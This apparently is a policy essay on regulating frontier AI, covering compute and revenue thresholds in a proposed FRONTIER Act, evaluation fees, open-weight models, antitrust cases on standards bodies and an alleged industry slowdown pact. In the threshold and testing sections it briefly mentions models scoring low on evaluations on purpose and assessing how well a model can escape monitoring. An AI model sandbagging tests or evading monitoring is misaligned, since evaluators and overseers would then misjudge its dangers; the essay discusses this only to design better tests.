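| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also retain a licensed auditor to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

Representative Scott Franklin said the tiers would let "smaller innovators" build technology instead of dealing with red tape, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). His claim is largely consistent with the numbers. A company at the bottom of the large tier has spent $1 billion in three years, and three yearly audits at $5 million each would add 1.5% to that spending.

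However, the exemptions leave a gap, because a developer enters a higher tier only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending figures. A company that had spent $20 billion on research but had not yet sold anything would stay in the lowest tier, even if it had the most capable model in the world and used it internally. It would need neither a yearly audit nor a licensed auditor. The Commerce Secretary could still issue an emergency order against it, but would have less information to base the order on. Spending alone would be a better test for the top tier, because revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's research is.

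Size tiers can also discourage growth. When the government exempted small companies from the audit rules of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, some seem to have stayed small to keep the exemption. Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found in a 2009 study that companies below the $75 million threshold invested less and paid more cash to shareholders than expected. AI developers have little reason to stay small, because an audit would cost them a few million dollars while avoiding it could mean giving up billions in revenue.

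The sudden start of the duties is a more practical problem. Once the law had been in force for a year, a company that entered the large tier would have 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor with experience of frontier model safety. Very few auditors have that experience, and the fine for missing the deadline could reach $1 million a day. For the first very large developers, the bill makes the deadline depend on whether a licensed auditor can take a new client. It should do the same for later entrants, who will look for an auditor after the established companies have booked the best ones.

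### What a compute line misses

All three tiers apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Many laws and proposals use a threshold of this kind because developers can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and because models trained with more computing power have usually been more capable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) advised regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures.

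Anthropic published evidence in December 2026 that a threshold of 10^26 operations misses important models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist that developers limit themselves partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stated that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models set new performance records.

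*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the figure includes the later training, citing a clarification on social media. The FRONTIER Act counts later training too. A commenter on the post guesses that Mythos and Fable were above the bill's threshold. If so, Anthropic would be a frontier developer under the bill, but it could release most of its other models without the reports the bill requires for frontier models. A company that trained only models as efficient as those other models would escape the whole bill, including the emergency orders.

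Later training can also change a model greatly with relatively little computing power. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The two companies measure loss on different data, and the index scores come from different test settings, so only the large differences are informative.

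The compute line will miss more models each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would review the thresholds at least every two years and take such advances into account, but they could only raise the thresholds, even though better algorithms are the main reason they might want to lower the compute line.

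A lower threshold can cover too many companies. Anthropic's draft bill would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, and David Sacks objected that this would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he compared the threshold with leading models at about 10^27 operations and warned that larger companies could absorb the costs more easily. GPT-6 Astra is near 10^27, but most Claude models are much closer to the proposed threshold. Sacks's argument about cost is stronger, because a $5 million evaluation would add more than a third to the cost of a training run at 10^25 operations.

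The number of models above the line would also grow quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, concludes that regulators will have to handle a large number of models or keep raising the line. Setting the line relative to the largest training run would keep the number steadier. But a line at a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's run, about 9.4 × 10^25 operations, would still miss many of the Claude models.

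Under California's frontier AI law, the California Department of Technology must review which developers the law should cover. It has to consider how early developers can know whether they are covered, how simple this is to determine and whether outsiders can verify it, but no single measure does well on all three.

| Measure | When the developer knows | Whether outsiders can check | Main error |
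|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Roughly, before training | Often not: about half of notable models have no public figure | Misses efficient models |
| Capability score | After training | Yes, once they can use the model | A model may score low on purpose, and benchmarks wear out |
| Revenue and spending | Before training | Mostly for public companies | Misses dangerous models from companies with few sales |

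Ho and colleagues' method places results from different benchmarks on one scale. This makes the capability score more practical, because regulators could replace an outdated benchmark without changing the threshold.

The best design would probably use two stages. Every model above a low compute threshold would take a cheap set of standard tests, and only those with high scores would go through the full evaluation. Suppose 200 models exceed 10^25 operations and 15 of them have dangerous capabilities. Full evaluations of all 200 at $5 million each would cost $1 billion. If the standard tests cost $50,000 per model, testing all 200 and fully evaluating the 15 would cost $85 million. A start-up with an ordinary model would pay $50,000 and could sell it as soon as the results arrived.

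The cheap tests would sometimes miss a dangerous model, particularly one that underperformed deliberately. An evaluator could reduce that risk by fully evaluating a few low-scoring models chosen at random. Kaplan's own answer is to look beyond capability scores. Anthropic proposes also assessing how well a model can escape monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors, with independent evaluators inside the companies. That would catch more of the risk, but a small developer would probably struggle to host such evaluators without help.

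### Paying for the tests and limiting the wait

The FRONTIER Act makes large developers pay fees that cover the cost of registration, but it doesn't specify how to divide them. An equal fee would take a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue, as a $5 million evaluation does, though the amounts would be smaller. If developers instead paid 0.1% of their revenue into a common fund, one earning $50 million would pay $50,000 and one earning $50 billion would pay $50 million, enough for ten full evaluations. The fund could also make evaluators more independent, since no developer would be paying its own evaluator.

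American drug regulation already works partly like this. In fiscal year 2025, the Food and Drug Administration charged about $4.3 million to review a new drug application that included clinical data, and it can waive the fee for a small company's first application. If testing is free, developers might submit unfinished models so that evaluators find the faults for them. A small charge and a limit of one free evaluation would discourage this.

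Deadlines for evaluators also help newcomers by letting them tell investors when they can expect to sell. A deadline works only if missing it has a consequence, such as giving the developer the right to release the model. But deadlines can also make evaluators careless. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before the regulator's deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The regulator disputed their data, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Allowing an AI evaluator one extension, for a specific danger it describes to the developer in writing, could prevent the worst mistakes. The evaluator should also start testing models in the order they arrive, so that a large developer can't move ahead of a small one.

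### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, whose weights (parameters) anyone can download, are a major source of competition. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer them, so rival hosts push the price down towards the cost of computing. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the most capable open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, are mostly Chinese.

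Nobody can recall the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. If a closed model has a flaw that causes $10 million of damage a month, and the developer withdraws it after one month, the loss is $10 million. If people keep using downloaded copies of an open model with the same flaw for two years, the loss is $240 million. A test before release is therefore worth far more for an open model, if it can find the flaw. The difference shrinks if another open model with the same ability would have appeared a few months later anyway. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would stop the developer and those working with it, but it could hardly reach a stranger with a copy on a private computer.

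The developer may also be unable to pay. Nvidia and Alibaba can easily afford an evaluation, but a university group or a few volunteers who adapt an existing model cannot. The FRONTIER Act is unclear about whether it covers such groups. Under the Act, the computing power behind a modified model includes the power used to train the original. Read literally, this could make a volunteer who slightly adjusted a large open model a frontier developer. The volunteer would have to publish a report, which could be short, but the penalty for breaking the rules could reach $1 million a day.

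Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, recommends matching duties to what a person knows and controls. His example is a California law that required operating systems to collect users' ages. The volunteers who maintain some versions of Linux keep no central user accounts, so they had no practical way to comply. Legislators then exempted anyone who distributes software under a licence that lets others copy, change and redistribute it. Colorado adopted a similar exemption. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act largely excludes free software supplied outside commercial activity and gives some organisations that support such software lighter duties.

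The same exemption would be too broad for frontier models, because a wealthy developer could avoid evaluation by publishing its weights under a free licence. A better rule would divide the duties among the people who can carry them out:

- The company that trains a large model from scratch has it evaluated before publishing the weights.
- Someone who modifies the model needs an evaluation only if the change adds a dangerous ability or removes a safeguard on which the original approval depended.
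- Commercial hosts check that the versions they sell have passed, and help pay for tests of models whose developers can't.

The third duty would also partly cover foreign models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls have to be applied at the right chokepoints. American cloud companies could be such a chokepoint for safety tests. Open weights also help evaluators, who can download a model and examine its internals without asking permission. The US government has already tested DeepSeek's models this way.

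The Manhattan Institute proposes using evaluation to increase competition. The large American developers want protection from antitrust liability so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft of their models. In exchange for this protection, they would have to publish open versions of capable models on a regular schedule, once each version had passed an independent risk evaluation. Start-ups could then build on these models without paying to train their own from scratch. The plan depends on an evaluator that is willing to refuse a release, because neither the developer nor the government could withdraw a model once it was published.

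## Competition law and incumbents' influence over the tests

A start-up that can pay for an evaluation and stay in business while it waits for the result may still fail because its competitors wrote the test. Every plan for AI evaluation needs help from established developers, who know most about how models go wrong. Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) limits how these developers may use their influence over the tests and what they may agree with each other about slowing AI development.

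### How a shared test can exclude a competitor

Suppose a committee scores safeguards on how reliably a model refuses dangerous requests and on how well the company spots and blocks customers who make them. Company A scores 90 on refusals and 40 on monitoring, while Company B scores 40 and 90. The pass mark is 70.

| Weights the committee chooses | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% refusals, 30% monitoring | 75, pass | 55, fail |
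| 30% refusals, 70% monitoring | 55, fail | 75, pass |

Competent experts could defend either set of weights. If Company A's engineers sit on the committee, they can choose the first set and sincerely believe in it, which makes bias very hard to prove.

The committee can also move the threshold that defines a frontier model. Hassabis expects the label to carry "significant prestige", so founding members might want a high threshold to keep the label for themselves, or a low one if they cared more about slowing down the companies behind them. Control of the testing queue lets them test their own models first. Anyone who examines a competitor's unreleased model also learns what it can do and roughly when it will go on sale, in time to cut prices or rush out a product. Musk's plan for mutual testing would give every developer this information.

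### Three Supreme Court cases

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A private plaintiff who wins receives three times the damage suffered. Courts automatically condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", under which they weigh how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps.

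The American Gas Association tested gas burners and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant Burners, a small manufacturer in Illinois, submitted its ceramic burner twice, and it failed both times. The company sued the association and ten of its members, claiming that the tests were not objective and that competing manufacturers influenced them, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961). It also claimed that gas companies in the association refused to supply gas for burners without the seal, so customers could not use its burner.

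The lower courts dismissed the case because Radiant had shown no harm to the public in general. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead, holding that a conspiracy to shut out one manufacturer could be illegal even if the business was so small that its loss hardly affected the economy. In reaching that decision, the Court assumed Radiant's claims were true, and it never decided whether the tests were biased.

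The case supports the rule that competitors may not jointly refuse to deal with anyone who fails an arbitrary test. The large cloud companies would risk breaking this rule if they agreed to host only models with a seal from a body they funded. Since the 1980s, courts have mostly treated such refusals as automatically illegal only when the group controls something competitors need, but computing power could well qualify.

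**Hydrolevel (1982).** The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a safety code for boilers, which 46 states had adopted. The code requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades when Hydrolevel began selling one with a time delay. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes what happened next:

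1. In early 1971 a large customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, switched to Hydrolevel.
2. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, drafted a letter asking whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer.
3. Another McDonnell & Miller executive sent the letter to ASME, whose staff passed it to Hardin as usual. Hardin called his reply "unofficial", which let him write it without consulting the subcommittee.
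4. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it on the society's stationery. It implied that time delays were unsafe, although a device mounted high enough could wait and still cut off the fuel in time.
5. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

Hydrolevel complained in March 1972, when James chaired the subcommittee. ASME replied 11 weeks later that the code did not forbid time delays, but it added a warning that James had suggested, and customers stayed away. After *The Wall Street Journal* reported the story in 1974, ASME investigated internally, cleared everyone and did not discover James's part in the original letter. He revealed it himself in testimony to a Senate subcommittee the following year. By the time of the trial, Hydrolevel had sold all its assets for scrap value, keeping only its claim in the lawsuit.

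The Supreme Court held ASME liable, even though James and Hardin had acted for their own purposes and the society had gained nothing. A standards body is liable for the actions of people who use its authority because it is in the best position to stop them. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the body would benefit from knowing as little as possible about what its volunteers were doing. An AI standards body would risk the same liability whenever an engineer on loan from one developer decided whether another developer's unusual safeguard met the standard.

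**Allied Tube (1988).** The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that most state and local governments adopt. In 1980 Indian Head, which made plastic pipes for electrical wiring, asked the association to allow them in buildings. An expert panel agreed, but the change also needed a majority at the annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel pipes, and other steel companies recruited 230 people, including sales agents and an executive's wife, to join the association and vote against the change. The companies paid more than $100,000 for memberships and travel, and group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's board decided that the steel companies had got round the rules but not broken them, so it rejected Indian Head's appeal.

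American law protects companies that lobby the government, even for selfish reasons. Allied Tube claimed this protection, arguing that it had only tried to influence a code that governments would adopt. The Court rejected this defence because companies with a financial interest that vote in a private body are themselves making a decision about the market, and competition law applies to that decision.

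The ruling leaves a large gap, because developers can be sued for packing a standards committee but normally not for persuading Congress to put the same biased test into law.

### Legal protection for standards bodies

After *Hydrolevel*, an honest standards organisation could also fear ruinous damages over one volunteer's misconduct. Congress reduced that risk in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, which requires courts to judge these organisations' standard-setting by the rule of reason. An organisation that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of starting work on a standard owes only actual damages if it loses a case, rather than triple damages. The Act also covers testing products against the standard.

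To qualify for the Act's protection, an organisation must have open procedures that balance the interests involved and provide for due process, appeals and consensus. A forum in which a few developers make the final decision would probably fail the balance requirement. The Act doesn't protect the companies that take part, so if the Hydrolevel case happened again, James's employer would still owe triple damages, which seems right because the employer had the motive.

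The European Union reaches similar results under Article 101 of its treaty. The Commission's 2023 guidelines say that an agreement on a standard normally raises no concern if it meets four conditions:

- every competitor in the affected market can take part;
- the procedure is transparent;
- nobody has to follow the standard;
- anyone can get access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

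An agreement that doesn't meet one of these conditions isn't automatically illegal, but the companies then have to examine its actual effects. If the members of an AI body promised each other never to release a model that failed the body's test, their agreement wouldn't meet the third condition. They could still defend it by showing that it was necessary, that users shared the benefit and that enough competition remained.

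### When government supervision protects a self-regulator

Supervision by a government agency can take a self-regulatory organisation largely outside competition law, but only for decisions the agency actually controls. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange ordered its members to cut their direct lines to an outside broker without giving him reasons or a hearing. The broker could sue because the SEC had no power to review that order. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the exchange fixed the commissions that brokers charged, which would normally be price-fixing. The Supreme Court protected the exchange from the antitrust claim because the SEC had authority over commissions and had used it.

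*Gordon* is a warning as well as a precedent, because investors had paid fixed prices for decades under official supervision that protected the exchange much better than it protected them.

A version of this rule applies to the states. Practising dentists held most of the seats on North Carolina's dental board, which told non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that such a board is exempt from competition law only if the state actively supervises it. A state AI board with a majority of developers would need the same supervision to be exempt.

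Hassabis's Standards Body would have no such protection in its voluntary stage unless Congress passed a law. Informal encouragement from a White House office would not be enough. If Congress made the tests mandatory and an agency reviewed each refusal, the body and its members would be much safer from lawsuits.

### An agreed slowdown

In his essay, Hassabis proposes that the body could coordinate a slowdown "if deemed necessary", but he does not say who would decide this. The legal risk depends mainly on who makes that decision.

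| Decision | Likely treatment in the United States |
|---|---|
| One developer waits on its own initiative | Lawful |
| A statute requires every developer to wait | Lawful, since the companies have agreed nothing |
| Developers agree to submit models to a common test 30 days before release | Rule of reason, and defensible if the test needs the time |
| Developers agree to train more slowly or to hold back better products | High risk, possibly automatic condemnation |

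*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) makes a slowdown hard to defend on safety grounds. An engineers' society had forbidden members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument. A company may defend an agreement by showing that it improves competition, but not by arguing that competition itself is bad. A common test can meet this standard because it helps customers compare products they can't inspect. The main benefit of a slowdown is a lower chance of disaster for everyone, including people who never buy AI, which is not a benefit to competition.

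Developers began to test these limits in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace and for the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman replied two days later that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

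On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, asking for triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. They say a slowdown makes their subscriptions worth less. Their complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" and cites no leaked documents. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk.

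According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs object to a private deal between the companies, but not to a company slowing down alone or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. To win, they will have to prove that the deal existed. Executives who praise the same essay have not necessarily promised each other anything, and weeks of talks about safety tests would be much easier to defend than a promise to delay a model. The plaintiffs, who are chatbot subscribers, would also have to show how much better their chatbots would have been without the deal.

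European law is at least as strict. Article 101 expressly mentions agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete by cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although the companies had the technology to do so. The Commission did not object to some of their other cooperation, including a common design for the filler neck of the cleaning-fluid tank.

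The car case also shows a danger in shared AI tests that is separate from slowing down. Developers could agree, openly or tacitly, to do no more than pass, in which case the standard would set a maximum level of safety as well as a minimum.

### Should Congress grant an exemption?

Supporters of an exemption base their argument on the pressure to race. Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down or race. The table shows the value of each outcome to the first developer, including its share of any harm.

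| | The other developer slows | The other developer races |
|---|---|---|
| **The first developer slows** | 8 | 2 |
| **The first developer races** | 10 | 4 |

Suppose two AI developers each choose whether to race or slow down. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get a payoff of 4, although both would get 8 by slowing down together. A binding agreement to slow down solves the problem. But *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust action can deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety testing and information sharing.

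Developers have some reason to fear antitrust liability for such agreements. If 50 million subscribers paid $20 a month and a jury decided that a six-month slowdown had cost them a tenth of their subscriptions' value over that period, the damages would be $600 million, or $1.8 billion after tripling. The plaintiffs could collect the whole amount from any one defendant. A small developer would be reckless to join even a harmless agreement if it thought a court might misread it.

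However, the same table describes a price-fixing cartel if "slows" is replaced with "keeps prices high" and "races" with "cuts prices". In both cases, the companies gain by agreeing to compete less. The two agreements differ only in their effect on outsiders, since a slowdown might save lives while high prices just cost customers money. The developers are badly placed to judge whether that benefit justifies the agreement, because they profit either way.

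Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give the most powerful companies in history an antitrust exemption, Huamani reports. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was also suspicious because he saw companies asking for both an antitrust exemption and "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion, but the administration later took a similar line, according to a Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

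I would also expect a cartel to try to bind its smaller competitors, although this feature is hard to interpret when judging motives.

If only the leading developers slow down, their followers can catch up, which is good for competition but does little for safety. An effective slowdown has to include the followers too, which makes it look much more like a cartel.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, asked a group of antitrust specialists about agreements to slow the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance from the agencies would help. The Justice Department can already tell companies in a "business review letter" whether it intends to challenge a plan, though the letter doesn't stop the companies' subscribers from suing. The FTC can also issue advisory opinions.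 One contributor asked the agencies to reply promptly and warned of a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

A narrow exemption for sharing warnings is much easier to justify than one for a slowdown, because developers can tell competitors about a new jailbreak without discussing prices or release dates. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bipartisan bill in July to protect developers that share information about threats. Congress gave companies similar protection in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats.

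Congress could order a slowdown itself or authorise an official to order one, so developers would not need an agreement among themselves. If that proved too slow in an emergency, the government could approve a temporary agreement, as it did in 2020 when it let medical suppliers coordinate deliveries during the pandemic. Officials should attend the meetings, publish the terms and set an early expiry date. The approval should cover only the slowdown, so that a side deal on prices would still be a crime.

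### Stigler's theory of capture

Competition law deals with agreements between companies, but it does little about a company that persuades the government to write rules in its favour. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually "acquires" its regulation and that regulators run it mainly for the industry's benefit. Companies want the state's power above all to keep out new competitors, and politicians want votes and money, which an organised industry can supply.

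The public usually loses contests with companies over rules because each person loses only a little. Suppose a rule costs 200 million users $5 a year each and gives five companies $200 million a year each. Both sides have $1 billion a year at stake, but a user has little reason to spend a day studying the rule to save $5, while each company can afford to hire many lobbyists.

One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline into the American market since its creation in 1938. He also found that in the 1930s, states set looser weight limits for lorries where farmers owned many of them, and stricter limits where lorries competed more directly with railways. His results for licensed occupations were weaker.

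The theory overreaches if applied to every rule. Congress abolished the airline board's control of routes and fares in the years after 1978, over the objections of most large airlines. President Trump asked why AI executives would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", Huamani reports. Stigler would answer that they expect a different kind of regulation. The charges that developers want to ruin themselves and that they want to shut out competitors can't both be right about the same rule, so the details of each rule matter more than who supports it.

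All four institutional forms are open to capture, though by different routes.

Government agencies depend on developers' help, and the White House showed its unpublished framework to the largest developers first. An agency can also serve a president's friends rather than the whole industry, a case that Stigler's theory of regulation explains less well.

Developer-funded bodies are under the industry's influence from the start, but it is unclear which members will dominate. The largest will pay most of the budget and lend most of the engineers, so smaller members may find that the "industry consensus" reflects the views of only three companies.

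**Licensed auditors** can favour their clients, and companies also have reason to lobby over the licensing rules. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to use such auditors. The bill would burden OpenAI more than its small competitors, so OpenAI's support isn't evidence that the bill is weak. Established auditors would form a second lobby, since they would benefit from costly rules and few new licences.

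**International committees** are no safer from incumbents' influence. In 2007 Microsoft wanted ISO and IEC to adopt its document format. After a Microsoft employee offered partners marketing support, more than 20 companies, mostly Microsoft partners, joined the Swedish committee just in time to vote for the format. Sweden's standards body cancelled the vote because one company had voted twice, but ISO and IEC adopted the format the following year. A committee far from Washington is harder for one president to control, but journalists and voters also find it harder to monitor.

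### Which safeguards would work

The most popular safeguard is a majority of outsiders on the board, but a bare majority is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a board has seven outsiders and six industry representatives, and the industry representatives always vote together. If each outsider independently has a 20% chance of siding with them on a given question, the industry has about a 79% chance of winning the vote.

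| Industry seats | Outside seats | Votes needed | Chance that the industry wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 7 | 79% |
| 6 | 7 | 9 | 15% |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 12% |

With six seats, the industry needs only one outsider's vote to win. Requiring nine votes makes it harder for the industry to change a rule, but it also lets the six industry members block a stricter one. Cutting the industry to three seats avoids that problem. The percentages are only a guide, because in practice outsiders influence each other and a chairman who controls the agenda can matter more than several votes.

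Seats for open-source developers would bring in people who notice when a rule assumes that every model runs on its owner's servers. But one or two members can't outvote the other members, and the choice of person is easy to manipulate. Meta and Nvidia have both published open models, so an executive from either could fill the seat without representing a volunteer project. Small open-source developers could elect their own members, as small brokerages elect three members of FINRA's board.

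Publishing the criteria would have helped Radiant Burners, which couldn't tell what its product had to do to pass, but it would not have protected Hydrolevel, because the boiler code was already public and the abuse was in a private letter interpreting it. A body that certifies AI models should therefore publish both its criteria and its interpretations of them, with the names and employers of the people who wrote the interpretations. It can keep the test questions secret. It should also fix the scoring weights and pass mark before anyone knows how its members' models score.

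The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2011) argues that experts with an interest can ethically take part if the committee balances the interests and everyone discloses theirs. Disclosure alone is too weak, because ASME could easily have known where James worked and still let him help with the reply to his competitor. Members should have to leave the room when the committee discusses a competitor's product.

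Hydrolevel and Indian Head both appealed through the procedures they had and gained little. Hydrolevel complained to a committee that took a suggestion from the man responsible, and Indian Head to a board that considered only whether its rules had been literally followed. A useful appeal would go to people outside the body that made the decision, who could judge whether it had a technical basis as well as whether it followed procedure. The appeal would also have to be fast, because the 11 weeks that ASME took to answer would use up nearly half of a six-month sales period.

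The least disputable safeguard is to keep competitors' data from the people who write the tests. Developers' engineers can suggest how to test for a danger without seeing another company's results, model or release date. Permanent staff should run the tests, and the body should bar them from joining a competitor of the companies they tested for about a year afterwards. Test-writers would learn less from real failures under this arrangement, so the staff would have to describe the failures to them without naming the company. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the engineers will often guess which one it was.
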